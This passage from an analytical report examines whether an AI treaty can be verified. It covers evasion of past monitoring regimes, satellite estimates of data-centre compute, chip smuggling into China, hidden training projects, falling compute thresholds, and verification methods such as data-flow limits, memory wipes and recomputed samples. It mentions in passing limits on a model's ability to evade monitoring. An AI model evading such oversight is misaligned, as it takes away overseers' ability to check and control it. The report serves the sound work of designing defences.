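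The record includes only known cases, so a successful evader would not appear in it. The strongest IAEA inspections also apply only to governments that accept them, and a government planning a secret programme has good reason to refuse. Even so, the record is evidence against the idea that evasion always catches up with monitoring. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes conspicuous equipment and a lot of time, which gave monitors several chances to notice.

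Monitoring mostly improved after failures. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, which led to stronger inspections. The discovery of Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led governments to combine trade and shipping data more systematically. If technology for hiding improves steadily while monitoring improves only after scandals, monitors could fall behind.

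### A simulated race

Allison and Herzog (2025) model this worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They score detection at 50 today and evasion at 20. The evasion score covers everything that makes a secret programme easier, including AI advice, 3D printing and simulation software. It grows quickly at first and levels off at 120. The detection score rises in steps, gaining 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven with ordinary investment. A crash programme, which they call a "moonshot", adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes detection more sensitive to any lead.

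The gap between the two scores sets the chance of detecting a secret programme, which never falls below 10%. States attempt such programmes at a combined rate of one every 20 years. In some versions, up to four times as many attempts take place once evasion is far ahead. The model then gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years:

| How fast evasion tools double | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary, with extra attempts | Crash programme, with extra attempts |
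|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they think governments would do better to control access to the technology or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb. They present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

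That is wise, because the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The model lets evasion reach 120 points but caps detection at 82 even under the crash programme, so evasion must eventually overtake it. In the slowest scenario, the crash programme seems to remove nearly all the risk, but by the model's own equation evasion overtakes detection about four months after the ten years end. The starting scores also imply that today's monitors have a better than 99.99% chance of detecting a secret programme, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Iraq. The rate of attempts is based partly on known programmes, so it leaves out any that were never discovered.

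One of the sensitivity results Allison and Herzog report also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but in their equation it lowers the risk by only about 6%.

The simulation's most doubtful assumption is that AI speeds up evasion continuously but improves detection only in rare jumps. Allison and Herzog have a reasonable argument for it, since companies improve general-purpose AI for profit while inspection agencies wait for budgets and permission. But agencies can buy general-purpose AI too. If their analysts could use each new model as soon as it came out, detection would improve more steadily and the results would be quite different, so the simulation is best read as a warning about institutions that are slow to adopt AI.

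### Aircraft on a Saudi runway

In February 2026 the United States was gathering aircraft in Saudi Arabia for a war with Iran. More than a week before the fighting started, the Chinese company MizarVision published a satellite image of Prince Sultan Air Base with a red box around each American aircraft and a label, apparently added by AI, giving its type. Aris (2026), in *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*, reports that the base held 21 refuelling tankers and six E-3 radar planes, about a fifth of the US E-3 fleet.

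Iran later fired missiles at the base. Shanaka Anslem Perera, a commentator whom Aris quotes, infers that China was sharing satellite intelligence with Iran, and says that "the age of hidden buildups is over". His inference about China is a guess, because Iran knew where the base was and the published image does not show what else China gave it.

The second claim is stronger, at least for large aircraft parked in the open. Satellites could already photograph aircraft sharply enough to identify them, but AI lets a small company label every aircraft at many bases and publish the results before the next pass. The images showed which aircraft had arrived, but not whether or when Washington would use them. The build-up was public, and the war went ahead anyway. When commercial providers restricted access to sharp images during the war, the monitoring companies' customers could no longer see what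 was happening. An American government has much less influence over a company in Hangzhou than over one at home.

### What decides the result

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that evasion cancelled the whole gain from better monitoring. Evasion often reduced the gain, but the size of the reduction varied widely.

| Case | Opening for evasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon clearing | Patches under 25 hectares and forest outside the survey | Large real fall; evasion explains perhaps a quarter of the apparent gain after 2008 |
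| US air monitors | Published schedule | Air 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, over 7% when pollution had been high |
| Chinese air monitors | Officials' control of the figures | Automation exposed about a third of the pollution |
| Nuclear inspections | Undeclared sites | Early inspectors missed programmes; no known major failure after reform |

The fishing study and the Saudi images are missing from the table because neither shows how the watched party responded.

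Known thresholds are the best predictor of evasion. Brazilian landowners switched to clearing plots smaller than 25 hectares, American counties cut pollution on the one day in six when air was monitored, and Iraq built away from its declared sites. Earlier studies of Chinese air data also found suspicious readings around a pollution index of 100, an important official cut-off. But a threshold does less damage when staying under it takes extra effort. A farmer who clears 20 hectares at a time gets less land for the same effort, which may be one reason total clearing fell so far.

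Fixed sites are easier to monitor, mainly because monitors have more time. An aircraft can leave before anyone acts on a picture of it, but cleared land stays cleared, and a farmer who wants to use it has to be there. A reactor also stays in place, although Iraq showed that a fixed site can remain secret for years if nobody looks beyond the declared ones.

Tougher penalties can deter violations, but they can also lead violators to hide better. Brazil's police made a difference because they could destroy a tractor. But the American air gap was largest in places with high pollution and a history of penalties, and Richards and colleagues expect PRODES to become less accurate as the punishments tied to it get tougher. The deterrence formula leaves out this effect because it treats the chance of detection as fixed. Suppose a violation gains 10 if undetected and costs 40 if detected. Deterrence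 then requires a chance of detection above 20%, and monitors achieve 25%. Doubling the penalty to 80 lowers the requirement to about 11%. But if the tougher penalty also leads cheats to hide better, and detection falls to 10%, the chance of detection is below even the lower requirement and the agreement fails.

Richards and colleagues suggest separating the monitoring system from the punishment. A treaty can't do that completely, since its parties monitor each other so they can respond to violations. But it can use a second source of data that plays no part in routine checks, like the satellites in the American and Chinese studies. A violator then has to fool an instrument without knowing what it measures or when.

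### From landowners to great powers

Most of these results concern people whose government can punish them. Nobody can enter China or the United States and destroy a data centre the way Brazilian officers destroy a tractor. Averages also mean less when there are only two parties. A 25% cut in clearing is a success when thousands of landowners each do a little damage, but a single secret project could cause an agreement on a decisive technology to fail. The landowners who seem to have evaded monitoring best had probably hired mapping experts, and a great power can hire far better experts.

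Some differences between these cases and AI favour the monitors. Brazil had to watch an area nearly half the size of continental Europe for thousands of small offenders, while American and Chinese intelligence agencies can each concentrate on one rival. States also have long experience of verifying arms agreements, and the missile treaties are direct evidence about great powers. But those treaties covered objects that inspectors could count, and both governments mostly wanted to keep the deal.

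The studies of firms and local officials apply best to monitoring within a country. Before Washington or Beijing can honour an AI agreement, it has to know what its own companies and provinces are doing, and it might not know if, for example, chips are being smuggled. China's use of air monitors shows that a central government can stop its own officials from sending it false figures if it no longer relies on them to do the reporting. That would help an honest government keep its promises, but it would not help the other side tell whether the government was honest.

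Brazil's experience in the Amazon suggests setting an agreement's legal limit well above the smallest activity monitors can detect. Brazil banned most clearing of any size but could see only patches above 25 hectares, so landowners could illegally clear smaller patches unseen. If a treaty capped AI training at ten times the size of the smallest project its monitors could reliably find, a cheat would have to split a forbidden project into more than ten pieces to hide it.

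## Whether a large AI project can be hidden

Setting a limit safely above the smallest project that monitors can find works only if projects below the limit can't do much harm. That is roughly true of deforestation in the Amazon, where a small clearing does little damage. It may not be true of AI, because the number of chips a dangerous project needs could keep falling even as monitors get very good at finding chips.

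### Estimating a data centre's size from above

Almost all the electricity that goes into an AI chip comes out as heat, and most large AI data centres get rid of it with equipment that stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses that equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do:

1. Researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements, permits or satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish it from a warehouse.
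2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit.
3. They multiply the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the power available to the computing equipment.
4. They divide that power by what one chip and its share of the server need. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from estimates of which company owns which chips.
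5. They convert the total into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a water-flow figure in a permit document. Permits also provide information that a photograph can't, such as how many buildings a company plans. Air-quality permits list the backup generators because their diesel engines pollute.

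Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Errors in practice have been smaller. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's output was between 77% and 118% of it, and Epoch expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch has also made worse mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

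A treaty could still work if estimates of a site's computing capacity were off by a factor of two. If inspectors find an undeclared building full of AI chips, it hardly matters whether it holds 50,000 or 100,000. Missing the building altogether is much worse, and Epoch AI's accuracy on known sites is little evidence of how often that would happen. Epoch now tracks 96 data centres, which it estimates hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. That share isn't a detection rate, because Epoch concentrates on large sites in the United States and hasn't tried to find everything. Epoch does say that its method struggles with sites below 100 megawatts, which often attract no news coverage and together could hold a significant amount of compute. It also struggles with Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Even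 when a building's capacity is known exactly, it may be unclear who is using it.

Researchers have disagreed about how much satellite images can add. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought in late 2024 that the images were of limited use, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation accepts that the images don't show the chips, but argues that they still give a rough estimate of capacity and an independent check on construction. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, activity on the ground did not match what the companies had announced. Epoch's later results support the Federation's view on capacity. Neither side tested whether satellites could find a site that somebody wanted to hide.

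The closest thing to a test in China is a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and tracks each building. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood overhead, so the analysts judged that it wasn't running at full capacity. By May, they could see cars parked in front and coloured smears on the fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording, and they marked the building as operating. A small institute with commercial images can therefore tell roughly when a Chinese data centre switches on. However, an official ceremony had marked the start of construction, and the local government later announced that one building had passed its completion checks. The builders of a covert project would avoid such publicity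 and might well cover the fans with a roof.

Horinger is also small by current standards. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Better chips make a large AI project harder to find, because they do more computing for the same power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the first building at that site, which opened in 2024, gets about 40,000 H100-equivalents from 79 megawatts. Epoch expects a fifth building, due in 2028, to get about 400,000 from the same power. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 1,000 megawatts at the first building's efficiency, but only about 100 at the fifth's. Epoch starts to miss sites at around that size.

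How easily a project can be hidden therefore depends heavily on the type of chip it uses. Horinger runs on Huawei chips and uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so half a million H100-equivalents would again need about 1,000 megawatts. A secret Chinese project using such domestic chips would be much easier to see from above than one using the newest foreign chips, which it would have to smuggle in.

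### The chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions for most of that time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's, and comparable to what xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time.

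Epoch made two separate estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one from evidence on how chips leave the legal supply chain and one from evidence on how dealers sell them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

| | Leaving the legal supply chain | On sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Reporters' counts of dealers and the size of their deals |
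| Main guess | The share of smuggling that has come to light: 10% to 80%, median 25% | Chips sold per dealer each year: mostly 204 to 12,000 |
| Median result | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The two medians are close, but each depends on an unmeasured number. Epoch based its 25% figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% of smuggling had surfaced, and 3 million if only 10% had. Epoch says the evidence is too weak to choose confidently between those rates.

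Two other estimates are compatible with Epoch's range, but they support it less than independent estimates would. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the think tank's, and Epoch used the think tank's method for counting dealers, so an error in that method would affect all three estimates.

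C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for the same trade in public documents. In September it reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months, as part of much larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It reported too on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the total. In a single other case, the US Justice Department alleges that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of hardware, nearly 200 times the value of all 50 shipments. If that is true, the findings understate the total by a very wide margin, and records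 that mention a chip by name show very little of the trade.

Hundreds of thousands of chips have probably evaded US export controls, but most of the differences between those controls and a treaty would help the monitors. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, and Beijing never promised to stop it. American investigators have to work from outside the country, largely by following exporters' paperwork. Under a treaty like Plan A, China would have agreed to declare its chips, so an undeclared cluster would be a violation, and inspectors could ask to see a particular chip in a particular rack.

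The smuggled chips were also spread among many companies and institutes, most of which presumably wanted them for ordinary business. A covert project would have to gather hundreds of thousands of chips under one command and keep them running for years.

However, an intelligence service buying chips for its own government would not need to advertise, as dealers in smuggled chips do. Reporters were able to count those dealers through their advertisements. The service could also order companies to keep quiet and use only suppliers it already controls. Epoch's detection rates come from smugglers working for profit, so they may be too high for a state that is cheating.

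Beijing could also unintentionally leave hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips out of its first declaration. Kokotajlo thinks this kind of mistake could cause a deal to fail.

### What a covert project would have to work with

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal begins, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A.

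Epoch's figures suggest that the top of that range is a little low. The median estimate of smuggling through 2025 was 3% of the world's compute. Excluding the chips in known cases leaves about 1.6%, which smugglers obtained without a state's planning. But they had more than a year and faced no treaty. Old chips also become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be only 0.3% of that.

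In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total. The group's median estimate for such a project is higher, around 1.5 million, but doesn't account for the chance that someone later discovers the project.

Half a million chips are plenty for training a single model. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40% of that rate, half a million of them would perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the models it released in 2026, as the next part of the evidence shows.

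Research takes far more compute than a single training run because developers have to try many ideas that fail, so the AI Futures Project expects the covert project to move slowly. About half of the world's compute in 2029, or 100 million H100-equivalents, would be used for AI research. That is 200 times what the covert project has. How much this would slow the covert project depends on how strongly compute affects progress, which nobody knows with any precision. Suppose that the declared projects, at full speed, would need one more year to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

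| If the speed of research rises with | The covert project would need |
|---|---|
| Compute | 200 years |
| The square root of compute | 14 years |
| The cube root of compute | 6 years |

In *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The covert project finishes too late to disrupt that plan in the table's first two rows, but several years before 2040 in the third. The table also assumes the covert project must make every discovery itself, although Plan A's research transparency would let it copy many of them.

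Because algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not, the paper proposes that declared projects advance mainly by adding compute. Some advances are also hard to copy even when published, such as very large collections of training tasks, or methods that help only at a very large scale. The paper states with great confidence that no covert project will exist by 2040, because it predicts reliable lie detection and better ways of checking AI activity by then. Without those tools, it still rates a project of this size as very likely to be discovered, but with less confidence.

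A small error in the first declaration could matter more than the smuggling. Friedman notes that Plan A seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. In 2029 the remaining 1% would be 2 million H100-equivalents, four times the size of the covert project in the scenario. Some of it would be in ordinary offices and universities that nobody suspects, but inspectors would have to confirm that it was there.

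The danger of a hidden project also depends on how much compute everyone else has. Some people would rather dismantle the chip supply chain than monitor it, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might then be decisive. The same cluster would give little advantage over rivals with 200 million chips.

### How much training a powerful model takes

All of this counts hardware, which is only a proxy for what governments usually want to know about, a rival's AI capabilities. Figures that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 suggest that it is a worse proxy than most people had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates had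 typically been too high.

On November 30 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued against a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he called it about 100 times below the level of leading models, which would put them at 10²⁷. More careful outsiders came closer but were still wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for one family of Claude models. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware behind that family after the disclosure. He also pointed out that "most" models need not include Anthropic's strongest, which may well have used more.

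These mistakes should worry anyone who plans to judge a rival's AI by satellite. Even in the United States, where permits and leaks are plentiful, outsiders with good estimates of the size of data centres overestimated how much of that capacity went into a given model. About 16,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At the efficiency of Google's first building in Omaha, they would draw about 32 megawatts, well within the range where Epoch says it misses sites.

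The 32-megawatt figure leaves out failed experiments, earlier models and the chips that serve customers, so it doesn't show that a developer could build a leading AI company in a building with that much power. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a covert project that already knows what to do can skip much of that extra computing, which is why leaked or published methods matter so much.

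Capability also comes from stages of training that older measures don't count. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). In Kaplan's data, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 12 points lower. A treaty that limited only pretraining would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather limit several things at once, including the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring. Outside evaluators would need to work inside the laboratories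 to check these limits, which would give up most of the advantage of monitoring from a distance.

Anthropic has concluded more simply that domestic law should use a lower compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, adds that the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he thinks his company trains more efficiently. Anthropic's willingness to accept extra regulation makes it fairly credible on this point, although it also benefits from a reputation for efficiency.

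### How long a threshold lasts

Lowering a threshold tenfold buys a limited amount of time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests from different years on a single scale of ability and difficulty. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and estimate how much less training compute a given level of ability needs each year. Their answer was about six times less. If a result needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

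C / gᵗ.

With C = 10²⁶ and g = 6, the same result needs 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, operations after two years. That is below both Anthropic's old and new thresholds. A job that needed 16,000 H100s for three months would then need about 450 for the same time.

The rate is contested. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of three a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly later models matched the ability of earlier ones between 2023 and 2025, and found a factor of 16 to 60.

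| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The highest figures are probably too high. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few wasteful models drive the result, notably Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods, which made it easier for later models to match them with less. Without those models, the reader expected a rate close to the older estimates. This objection seems right for a treaty that starts from models as efficient as Anthropic's, which have less waste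 left to remove. But a covert project would be catching up to an existing model, and if the first dangerous model were a wasteful one, the faster rates would apply.

The formula also calls for caution because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new method makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A gain that researchers measured on the largest models may therefore be smaller for smaller training runs. The loss might be slight for a project still using 10²⁴ operations, but it would be more serious for one trying to get down to 10²², as in the bottom row of the table.

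An agreement could slow these gains by restricting research as well as compute. But research leaves fewer traces than a data centre does, and a covert project that kept working while everyone else stopped would be the only one to make these gains.

### Spreading the work out

A cheat might divide a training run among many small sites instead of hiding one big building. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how the parties to its proposed treaty could detect this. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. After simulating distributed training runs, MIRI added a second limit based on the chips' memory, which it estimates would nearly double a cheat's costs and force it to use five times as many sites.

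A hidden project with more sites has more people and purchases to explain. MIRI expects a hidden network to need tens of thousands of locations, each with technicians to set it up and maintain it, and its proposed treaty would protect and reward any technician who reported the work. The parties would also find and track nearly all existing chips at the start, leaving few to divert. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the rest. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be unlikely to stay secret.

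For a project on the scale of today's leading models, this is convincing, since a tip from any one of thousands of technicians could start an investigation. But as models need less compute, they can be trained at fewer sites. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, then in a little under four years, 16 H100s running for three months could produce a result that now takes 10²⁶ operations. There would be no network of sites to find, and the cluster would be too small to require registration. MIRI could lower the limit again, but that would mean inspecting people who own very few chips and have no interest in building anything dangerous.

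### Different conclusions from the same numbers

Designers of agreements can cite these figures in support of the reasoning behind Plan A. If 99.75% of the world's compute is in declared data centres, a covert project should fall further behind each year. This gives everyone else time to prepare defences, which is what Baker and colleagues want verification to do.

People who doubt that monitoring can keep up care more about the absolute amount of hidden compute. backslashN argued that Kaplan's disclosure was bad news for most proposals that rely on checking compute. Plan A counts on declared projects staying ahead until hidden compute becomes dangerous, which may happen soon or may already have happened. Another reader inferred that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had modelled, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

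Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that training Claude Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the past year's improvements had cut the computation needed by a factor of three, so repeating the training would still take 10²⁶. This is somewhat reassuring about companies and criminal groups with a few hundred chips, but much less so about a government with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could do it in three days.

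Which view is right depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop a rival from winning a race, the evidence favours the monitors, at least while the declared projects keep advancing, because a covert project running on 0.25% of the world's compute looks weak. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a system above some fixed level of ability, the monitors have perhaps a few years before such a system can be built in a facility they can't find. A long pause would increase this danger by giving a covert project time to catch up, and Plan A's open research would help it do so.

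## Whether compliance can be proved without giving away secrets

Once a government has declared a data centre, monitors know where its chips are but still have to find out what the chips are doing. The host will resist if that exposes its models, its training methods or its customers' messages. None of the methods below can solve the separate problem of undeclared sites.

Suppose the host promises that a declared data centre will run existing AI models for customers but not train new ones. Running existing models is called inference, and it uses the same chips as training.

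The monitors don't need perfect proof. At the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate, 0.1% of the world's AI compute would escape monitoring. If the monitors could make secret training on declared chips a thousand times slower, the declared chips together would add about as much to a covert project as the hidden 0.1%, so tighter restrictions would help little. By the same reasoning, a slowdown of about 70 times would be enough if 1.4% escaped.

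### The locks already built into chips

Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, which means they can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which program ran. In Lawfare, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

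However, users have to trust the company that designs the chips and manages their secret keys. American companies design most of the leading chips, so Beijing would have to trust firms that answer to the US government. The sealed area also usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

Four other methods try to avoid this dependence.

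| Method | Whose hardware must be trusted | What the host may reveal | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow limits | Monitors must trust the meter or limiter | The volume and timing of its traffic | Four AI chips |
| Memory erasure | Monitors need not trust the host's chips | Almost nothing | A small computer and one tray of AI chips |
| Recomputing a sample | Each side can rely on its own devices | Short secrets, if the sealed cluster leaks | Some parts, but no complete system |
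| Zero-knowledge proofs | Each side can rely on its own computers | Often the model's basic layout | Mostly small models |

### Limiting the flow of data

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once. Each copy studies different text and works out how the model's numbers should change, and then the copies combine their changes. During inference, one copy can answer a customer without consulting the others. A limit on data flow uses this difference:

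1. Engineers divide the chips into small groups and leave the fast connections inside each group.
2. They remove or slow the connections between groups, leaving enough capacity for questions and answers.
3. A meter raises an alarm when traffic exceeds the agreed rate, or a limiter holds it below that rate.
4. A special procedure lets the host load an approved model, which briefly takes far more capacity than inference.

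Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One full set of changes is about 1.3 trillion bytes. If each group sends and receives a set every ten seconds, it moves about 270 billion bytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving customers needs about 1.4 million bytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

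The idea was also tested on two machines with two chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference moved about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Switching to a training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining traffic still set off the alarm because it came in bursts far above the limit.

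A physical limiter would have prevented the bursts but not necessarily the training. At one megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours to send. Training larger models would be slowed more, since a single uncompressed update of a trillion bytes would take over 11 days. Nobody has shown how well low-communication methods work for leading models spread over thousands of racks, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

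Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install the simple software this method needs in a couple of person-weeks. The method is also fairly private, because the host can encrypt everything that passes through. But their meter ran on the machines it was measuring, so a dishonest host could easily have made it report false figures. They acknowledge this, and see this version as a way to build confidence within one country. Rival governments would need a separate device that the monitors could check. Amodo has built an early limiter for individual trays of chips.

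A more basic weakness is that reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of a model's ability, consists largely of inference. Its traffic may therefore differ much less from inference traffic than ordinary training's does. Data-flow limits also can't show which model is answering customers.

### Proving that memory is empty

A group of chips can work alone and save its progress even if it can hardly communicate. Regular erasure would remove that progress, but the monitors need proof that it happened, because the host's machines could report an empty memory while keeping a copy. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to get this proof:

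1. The monitors send the machines a random starting number.
2. The machines use it to calculate a long series of filler numbers, and write them over all the memory at once so that nobody can move data from one part to another.
3. The monitors ask for the numbers at randomly chosen places and allow about a millisecond for each reply.
4. Correct replies show that the filler is really there, which leaves no room for anything else.
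5. The host loads an approved model and goes back to serving customers.

The deadline prevents a cheat from throwing the filler away and recalculating each number when the monitors ask for it. In Amodo Design's test, the main processor could perform 40,900 steps of the calculation in a millisecond, so the engineers used only numbers that would take at least 65,536 steps to recreate.

The monitors can check a random sample of locations instead of every one, because small chances of detection add up over many questions, as they do over many insiders who might talk. With 300 random questions, the monitors have a 95% chance of catching a host that keeps back 1% of its memory. They need about 3,000 for the same chance of catching one that keeps back 0.1%.

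Inspectors checking that memory has been erased don't have to trust the host's chips, but they must know how much memory the machines contain. A few parts of that memory, such as those holding the program that does the erasing, are hard to overwrite. Amodo Design hopes to get these below one gigabyte in total. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo's engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe it.

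The main drawback is lost working time. Amodo Design ran tests on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and on a tray of Nvidia H200 chips. It then estimated that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. The test disk slowed to about 160 megabytes a second, and at that speed wiping 15 terabytes would take more than 24 hours.

One 43-minute wipe a day would use 3% of a tray's time, while one every hour would use 72%. If the engineers had to wipe the disks as well, a daily wipe would leave no time for customers' work. They could avoid this by keeping the disks outside the groups of AI chips. Amodo Design plans to study what such a data centre would look like.

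Erasure and data-flow limits work better together than separately. A group limited to one megabyte a second can send out at most 86 gigabytes in a day, less than a tenth of a trillion-byte model. If the monitors also wipe the group's memory every day, the host can save only the progress that fits in those 86 gigabytes. How much fits depends on how far developers can compress it, and they keep getting better at compression.

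### Recomputing a random sample

Neither limits nor erasure shows that the answers leaving a data centre came from an approved model. The monitors can check this by running some of the work again. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that rerunning work would require computing equipment both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". Newer designs are meant to remove that requirement.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to record the evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone with the data can calculate it, but nobody can practically recover the data from it or find different data with the same hash. With the later check added, the procedure goes like this:

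1. A device copies all traffic between the data centre and the outside world, and sends the monitors a hash of each batch.
2. The host stores the original data.
3. The monitors later choose some hashes at random.
4. The host puts the matching data into a sealed computing cluster. If it has changed anything, the hash no longer fits.
5. The cluster gives the approved model the same questions and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.
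6. Only the result of the comparison leaves the cluster.

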